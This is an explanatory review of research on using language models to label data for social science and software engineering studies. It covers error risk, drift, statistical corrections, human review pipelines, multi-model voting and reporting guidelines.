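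The study used 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers built 2,361 hypotheses from these tasks, each comparing two groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested every hypothesis with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. This took 13 million labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

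| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is the average of two figures, the top row and the sum of the next two rows. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models and Llama 3.2 (1B) the highest. Labels assigned at random had a risk of 53%, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing.

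GPT-4o's 31% risk is measured against results from human labels, which are themselves estimates and may be wrong. When a human-label result is close to the threshold of p = 0.05, a second human team might also have got a result on the other side of it. Baumann and colleagues compared the models with random labels rather than with a second human team, but they found that uncertainty in the human labels made little difference to their estimates. Errors were most common near the threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%, but they also occurred with strong effects.

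More accurate models had a lower risk of wrong conclusions on average, but on one task a combination of model and prompt with an accuracy score (F1) of 93% still had a risk of 50%. How much human annotators agreed with each other on a task did not predict the risk. Passing Calderon, Reichart and Dror's test for replacing a human annotator did not guarantee sound conclusions either.

A researcher could easily manipulate a finding by choosing the model and prompt. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. A researcher could also hide a real difference in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. These figures include very small models that a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and hide one in 68.1%.

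The study also found that the style of prompt hardly mattered on average, so prompts with examples or longer instructions were not generally safer. Rewording a particular prompt can still change a particular result.

The tasks come from social science, and the best models in the study are now far behind the leading ones. Larger models had a lower risk, so models from late 2026 probably do better, though the gains were already shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models by only five percentage points.

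### Drift

A model's labels can also change during a study, which is called drift. One of several causes is the wording of the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings that had the same meaning. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

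Labels can also vary because the model itself changes. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a team that labels half its data in March and the other half in June may have used two different models. Rahman and colleagues could not tie their labels to a dated version because the service they used did not offer one. They recorded the dates and published every raw answer, so others can recheck the analysis but not recreate the labels.

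A model's answers can also vary with its settings and by chance. Even a temperature of 0, the least variable setting, doesn't guarantee identical answers. According to *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, answers can also depend on earlier messages in the same conversation and on instructions from the provider that the researcher may never see. The paper also found that software engineering researchers substantially underreport such threats.

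Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, propose a way to detect drift. They regard a model as a measuring instrument that researchers should recheck, much as a laboratory checks a scale with a known weight:

1. Set aside 50 to 100 items that at least two experts have labelled with good agreement (κ of 0.6 or more).
2. Have the model label these items at the start.
3. Have it label them again whenever the model version, the prompt or the settings change.
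4. Compare the two rounds by the change in κ and by the change in how often each label occurs.

They suggest the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the last comparison. It is 0 when two sets of labels have the same proportions and at most 1 on the usual scale. It is hard to interpret on its own, and plain percentages are clearer. If the share of issues labelled "bug" rose from 25% to 35%, the divergence would be only about 0.009, although the change could matter a lot to the study.

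OLAF is a position paper, and Imran and Zaman have not yet tested the procedure. The procedure's main weakness is its small sample. If none of 100 sampled labels changes, up to 3% of labels in the full dataset could still have changed. With 50 items, that figure could be 6%. A code that applies to 4% of comments would appear only two to four times in samples of these sizes, too few to notice a problem. The check also detects only changes in the labels, so it would miss a bias that was there from the start.

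### Correcting a percentage with a human-labelled sample

Researchers can correct for a constant lean if people label a random part of the data. Suppose that a model marks 30% of 10,000 comments as hostile. People also read a random 400 of them. In those 400, the model marks 31% and the people mark 25%, so the model's figure is 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the figure for the whole dataset gives the corrected estimate:

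30% − (31% − 25%) = 24%

The estimate is slightly below the 25% from the human labels because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of comments the model labeled hostile than the full dataset did.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea, long familiar from survey research, into a general method for use with machine learning. They also show how to calculate a 95% confidence interval:

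corrected estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / 400 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000)

The errors here are the differences between the model's label and the human one. Suppose that the model alone marked 36 of the 400 comments and the people alone marked 12. The variance of the errors is then about 0.116, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. (Strictly, the formula assumes that the 400 are separate from the 10,000, but the overlap hardly matters here.)

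| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only (10,000) | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| Human labels only (400) | 25% | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| Corrected estimate | 24% | 20.5% to 27.5% |

The confidence interval from the model's labels alone is the narrowest and most misleading, because it reflects the large number of comments but ignores the model's errors. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

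The corrected interval is somewhat narrower than the one from human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to read about 600 comments instead of 400 to reach the same precision. Developing a prompt may take longer than reading the extra 200. The model and the people disagreed on 48 of the 400 comments. If they had disagreed on more than 73, with the same overall difference, the corrected interval would have been wider than the human-only interval. *PPI++* (2023) presents an improved version of this correction that gives the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

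Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, that also works for comparisons and regressions. In its simplest form, it keeps the model's label for every unchecked comment. For each checked comment, it subtracts the model's label from the person's, multiplies the difference by the number of comments that the checked one represents, and adds the result to the model's label. Here each checked comment represents 25 (10,000 / 400), so one that the model marked (1) and a person did not (0) gets the value 1 − 25 = −24. Such values make no sense for a single comment, but their average over all 10,000 is again 24%, and researchers can use them in place of the labels in a later analysis.

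Both methods work however biased the model is, but only under certain conditions. The researchers must choose the 400 comments at random, or at least know each comment's chance of selection, and every comment must have some chance of being chosen. Checking only the comments that are hard for the model to label breaks this rule. The team also can't use the same 400 to improve the prompt, because the model would then be more accurate on them than on the rest. The model and prompt must stay the same throughout, so drift can invalidate the correction. Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct.

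Comparing groups takes many more human labels. If the 10,000 comments and the 400 checked ones are each split evenly between newcomers and regular contributors, and the model makes errors at the same rate as before, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points, so the study would usually miss a real difference of 5 points.

Baumann and colleagues found that adding human labels to the model's without a correction produced a false difference in 30% to 38% of cases where none existed. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections also raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%. Many of the models they tested were probably too inaccurate for the correction to help much.

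Rahman and colleagues corrected their results in another way. They used the 618 hand-labelled commits to estimate how often the models mislabelled each type of commit as each other type, then used those error rates to estimate the true shares from the models' totals. After this correction, defect fixes made up 24.0% of source code changes from supervised agents, 24.4% of those from Devin and 23.6% of those from people. The correction assumes that the models' error rates are the same in every group. When the researchers estimated the rates separately for each group, the interval for Devin widened from 19.5–29.3% to 16.5–38.3%.

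None of these methods corrects individual labels. In the example, the model still marks 3,000 comments as hostile, and judging by the sample, people would reject about 870 of them. A researcher who wants to quote hostile comments or build a theme from them still has to read the marked comments to remove the wrong ones. Reading only those comments would also miss the 300 or so hostile ones that the model didn't mark.

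## Dividing the work between researchers and models

Statistical corrections can fix errors in a percentage, but a team that uses a model still has to decide who labels the comments first, who checks the labels and who makes the final decision. How much time the team saves depends mostly on how much of the data people still read.

| Who labels first | Who checks | Who decides | What people read |
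|---|---|---|---|
| People | A model | People | Everything |
| A model | People | People | Everything |
| A model | A classifier that looks for likely errors | People, in the flagged cases | 1,874 of 124,757 conversations, plus a later check |
| Two models | A statistical method that weighs their labels | The method | About 500 of 35,278 comments |
| People, for a sample; then three models, for everything | People, with a second sample | People approve the codebook, and the models vote on each label | 100 of 256 threads |

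Having a model audit human coding doesn't reduce the reading people must do, but it can improve quality. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) uses a model to audit human teams' coding. The model reached a κ of 0.71 on well-specified codes, and its errors came mainly from vague codes and missing context. At that level of agreement, many of its objections will be wrong, so people have to judge each one.

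### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) searched 124,757 issue and pull request conversations from 340 projects for rude, dismissive or hostile language. Fewer than one conversation in 100 is toxic, so people would have to read many conversations to find a few examples. Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, was not good enough on its own, because it missed half of the 202 toxic conversations in a set of 898 that people had already labelled.

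The researchers divided the work into three steps:

1. Ministral 3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, reads each conversation once. It labels the conversation as toxic or not, and scores eight features from 0 to 10, such as hostility towards a person, rising tension and signs of agreement.
2. A Random Forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses the eight scores to estimate whether Ministral's label is wrong. The researchers trained it on the 898 labelled conversations.
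3. People read the conversations that the classifier flags and decide the label.

The classifier learns which mixtures of signals tend to lead to wrong labels from Ministral, such as a discussion that grows tense without any insults, rather than judging toxicity itself. In cross-validation on the 898 conversations, the 80 it flagged included about 54 of Ministral's 78 errors. Ministral's own confidence ratings were a poor guide because they were usually high even when its labels were wrong.

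The classifier flagged 1,874 conversations (1.5%) in the full dataset. Two people read 200 of these independently, agreed at a κ of 0.78, and divided the rest. The review took about 16 hours, or half a minute per conversation. At that pace, reading the full dataset would have taken roughly 1,000 hours. The reviewers changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic.

Rahman and colleagues then checked a random 5,000 of the conversations that the classifier had not flagged, and found 11 errors. From this, they estimate that 129 errors remain in the dataset and that 99.90% of the labels are correct. Labelling every conversation non-toxic would already be about 99.2% accurate, so the 99.90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The paper's numbers can also be used to estimate how many toxic conversations the pipeline found.

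| | Before human review | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.76% | 99.90% |
| Toxic conversations found | About 75% | About 90% |

The review was therefore much more useful than the small gain in accuracy suggests. But the pipeline still missed about 100 toxic conversations, compared with the 946 it labelled toxic. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four missed conversations in the sample, and the pipeline could have found anywhere from 78% to 97% of the toxic conversations. Three of the four were unresolved disagreements over an issue or pull request, so quiet hostility may be underrepresented in the results.

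The classifier was also less precise on the full dataset, where reviewers changed only 9% of the labels it flagged. In the first test, about two thirds of the flagged labels were wrong. Toxicity was much rarer in the full dataset, which makes false alarms more likely. The reviewers also saw Ministral's label and explanation while they decided, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves.

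The 16 hours don't include the check of 5,000 conversations, which would have taken about 40 more hours at the same pace. The check is worth the time because without it nobody would know how many toxic conversations the pipeline had missed.

### Weighing the labels of several models

Researchers can also reduce their reading by having several models label everything and combining the answers. A majority vote counts every model equally, including those that are often wrong. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each coder's error rates and gives more weight to reliable coders.

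Suppose that 20% of review comments are hostile. Model A finds 95% of the hostile comments and wrongly marks 2% of the others. Models B and C each find 60% and wrongly mark 20%. Now A marks a comment as hostile, and B and C do not. A majority vote would call it not hostile. The Dawid-Skene method compares how probable these three answers are in each case:

- if the comment is hostile: 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.030
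- if it is not: 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.010

The first is about three times as probable, so the method gives the comment a 75% chance of being hostile and sides with A.

Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method starts with a rough guess at the true labels. It uses that guess to estimate each model's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

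*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used the method on 35,278 source code comments that mentioned an AI tool, such as "suggested by Copilot". Two people first coded 500 comments for the type of task, such as testing or fixing bugs, and for how the AI had helped. Two open models, Gemma 4 (31B) and Nemotron-3-Super, then labelled all the comments. The models' labels differed on the type of task for 33% of the comments and on the kind of help for 43%.

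When two models disagree, there is no majority, and the labels alone can't show which model is wrong. The researchers therefore used 400 of the human labels to set the starting error rates and kept the other 100 to test the result. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive than κ to rare categories.

| | AC1 between the two people | AC1 between the combined labels and the final human labels |
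|---|---|---|
| Type of task | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| How the AI helped | 0.66 | 0.81 |

By this test, the combined labels were about as good as a human coder's, but the totals give less reason for confidence. Bug fixing was slightly more common than improving existing source code in the human sample (26 comments against 20), whereas improvements were about ten times as common as bug fixing in the combined labels (4,039 against 388). A random sample of this size would almost never reverse such a large difference by chance. The human counts add up to 544 for 500 comments, so they contain a mistake, but it is too small to explain the gap.

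Al Mujahid and colleagues conclude from the full dataset that developers don't often ask AI for help with bugs. That finding may only reflect how the models labelled the comments. The 100 test comments could not have revealed such a problem, since only about five of them would have been about bugs. The researchers could have applied the statistical corrections for a model's errors, using the 500 human labels to adjust the totals.

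### Why models that share errors gain little from voting

Dawid-Skene assumes that coders make their errors independently, so the calculation in the example counts B and C as two separate pieces of evidence. If C only repeated B's answers, its label would add nothing, and the chance that the comment is hostile would be 86% instead of 75%.

The toxicity study shows that real models' errors can be far from independent. The researchers tried to find Ministral's errors by flagging every conversation on which a second model, Qwen3-14B, disagreed with it. The two disagreed on 87 of the 898 conversations, but Ministral was wrong in only four of these. Since there were only two possible labels, Qwen must have repeated the other 74 of Ministral's 78 errors. Picking 87 conversations at random would have found about eight errors, twice as many.

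Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this dependence for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

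effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At the same correlation, any number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
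| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time on the first dataset. Dawid-Skene and other weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' actual accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would achieve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar results for ten open models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing models from different families or varying the prompts did not remove the shared errors.

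These studies did not use software engineering data, and voting can still help a little. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of app reviews in which a vote among three models slightly beat the best of them. A researcher also needs some human labels to know which model is best, but can use the same labels to check whether a vote improves on that model. Often it may not be worth paying for the others.

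### Model coders that discuss their disagreements

Human coders usually discuss the passages they disagree on. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had models do the same. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini coded texts from education, law, medicine and sociology, marking each code as present, absent or undecidable. They then discussed each conflict for up to three rounds and, when they agreed, wrote a rule for similar cases. Finally, they coded all the texts again using the discussions and rules.

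Agreement between the two copies was above 0.85 for every code, so a researcher who saw only the agreement would have thought the coding was excellent. But the copies' accuracy (F1) averaged only 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

Codes with longer discussions and fewer resolved conflicts tended to have more accurate final labels. Kim and Mitchell suggest that discussing borderline cases clarifies what a code covers. That may be so, but the evidence is a correlation across 20 codes. It could also be that the models had only a few, difficult conflicts on codes they already applied well. Accuracy was also higher where the models resolved fewer conflicts correctly, which is hard to explain if the discussions caused the improvement.

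Like human coders, the models acknowledged each other's points in their discussions and referred back to the codebook. But they rarely asked questions, and sometimes repeated an argument almost word for word. In one discussion about whether "what about negative harmony" was a genuine question, each model politely restated its position several times.

This kind of consensus doesn't replace a second human coder. Two copies of one small model probably make most of the same mistakes, and models that rarely ask questions are unlikely to object when the codebook is wrong. Newer models from different companies might do better, but the results on shared errors suggest that they would still miss some of the same things. The discussions could be more useful for finding unclear definitions that researchers could then fix.

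### What happens when people see the model's labels first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested having a person check every label a model suggests, in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, and a codebook with 20 labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without model suggestions, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4.

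| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1), measured against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions saved no time, though the groups that saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions changed the labels a great deal, even when people knew that AI had made them, and could have changed a study's findings. People working alone found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. People who saw suggestions found 19, which turned a rare reason into one of the more common ones.

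The experiment shows that the assisted labels can't be used to measure GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose only because the people it was compared with had seen its answers. The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, since GPT-4 may have noticed things that people missed.

Crowdworkers may also be easier to influence than researchers who know their topic. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), coders reported deleting AI-generated codes that lost the context. One rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the participant was still committed to their work. But these are the coders' own accounts, and people may not notice when a suggestion has influenced them. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), two annotators at first questioned a model's general labels but grew more comfortable with them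 over time.

Software engineering researchers already work this way. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), a DeepSeek model drafted codes for about two thirds of the participants' answers, and one person reviewed all the codes and corrected errors. The paper acknowledges that independent coding by two people would be more reliable. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer in this position may approve many codes they would not have written.

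It is less clear whether people also come to know their data less well. The crowdworkers who saw suggestions felt they understood the task and the community better. They did no better or worse on questions testing that understanding, but the questions were deliberately easy, and almost everyone had agreed on the answers in a pilot. An experiment on research would need to test what analysts remember about their interviews, or whether they notice a contradiction between two participants.

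### Coding a sample before looking at the model's work

Researchers can reduce this influence by coding some data before they see any model output. *TACT* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on this idea. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each read the data and propose codes with supporting quotations. A program checks that every quotation appears in the data, and a model merges the proposals into one codebook. Researchers code a sample on their own, compare it with the proposals, and approve or change the codebook. The three models then code all the data independently, and a code counts if at least two of them assign it. The researchers then code a second sample without seeing the models' labels and measure their agreement with the models.

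They tested it on 256 Stack Overflow threads about GitHub Copilot. Another team had coded these threads in 2023. The method has a basic version and a fuller one, in which models also critique each other's output and another model filters out codes that are unlikely to apply.

| | Basic version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Median agreement between the models (α) | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Agreement with the researchers on 50 threads (κ) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
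| Match with the other team's labels (F1) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Cost per 100 threads | $13.77 | $33.59 |

GPT-5.6 alone, with its own codebook, reached an F1 of 0.65. The full set of safeguards therefore helped, but the basic version already achieved most of the gain. The extra criticism made the models agree more with each other without bringing them much closer to the independent team. Part of this rise in agreement comes from the study's design, because all three models received only codes that had passed the same filter.

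With a κ of 0.79 to 0.85, the models applied the codebook much as the researchers did. This agreement is weaker evidence that the codebook was right, because the same researchers had designed the procedure and approved codes that mostly came from models. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers found no codes in their own first sample of 50 threads that the models had missed.

The two samples contained 100 of the 256 threads, and the researchers also reviewed 167 candidate codes against the evidence, so the human work was still considerable. The savings grow with the size of the dataset. For 3,000 responses, the default samples would total about 450, or 15%. Choudhuri and colleagues say that the procedure may add little if two researchers could code the data within a week. They also leave open whether analysts who use it still know what is in the data and empathise with the people it came from.

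### What the guidelines require

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 software engineering researchers, separate requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). The main ones for studies that use models as annotators are:

| Topic | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the model, its version and settings, its role and the prompts | Explain the purpose and expected benefits |
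| Replacing human coders | Explain whether and how the replacement is justified | Report agreement between models and with people, and check a sample against experts |
| Interpretive data | | Justify why a model is suitable for the task at all |
| Measures | Justify each measure and discuss its validity | Repeat the labelling and report how much the results vary |
| Other models | State whether the study tested if the results hold for other models or over time | Compare the results with those of an open model |

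Most of the requirements are about disclosure, so a study could meet them all and still have poor labels. Disclosure is meant to let readers judge the labels for themselves. It would be reasonable to require the comparison with human experts too, at least when a study's main findings depend on a model's labels, because even a detailed description of the prompt doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

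The guidelines treat agreement as reliable when α is at least 0.8, and as enough only for tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Ahmed and colleagues proposed a threshold of 0.5 for agreement between models, which the guidelines criticise as far too low. To build a set of human labels, two or three experts should first code a group of items together and write down their decision rules. They then code further groups independently, discuss disagreements and update the rules. Once their agreement has stayed above 0.8 for two or three groups, one person can continue alone. This procedure saves human time without a model, so it is a useful comparison for any claim about how much time a model saves.

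### The case for adoption

Trinkenreich, Blincoe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get on the Train or be Left on the Station* that software engineering researchers should actively adopt language models and shape how the field uses them. The paper came out of a symposium where ten researchers discussed what the technology improves, displaces and brings back, and what goes wrong when people take it too far.

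They think models are already displacing manual coding. In their view, this lets researchers analyse more data, include the views of people whom smaller studies overlook, and connect their findings to theories from other fields. Researchers could spend the time they save talking to colleagues and the people affected by their work, instead of writing more papers.

Trinkenreich and colleagues describe these effects as speculation, and the evidence supports some of them better than others. The toxicity study analysed far more conversations than its researchers could have read, and this changed at least one result. In an earlier study of 898 conversations, toxic ones had a median of 11 comments and the others had 6, but in the larger dataset the medians were 4 and 3. It is less certain that models will bring more varied viewpoints, since suggestions from a single model made the crowdworkers'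 labels more alike. The time savings also depend on people not checking every label, so it matters more which ones they check.

The paper recommends using models to augment researchers rather than replace them. It mentions the danger of shared errors and warns that relying on models too much could weaken researchers' skills. Someone who has rarely coded interviews by hand may find it hard to tell when a model has coded them badly.
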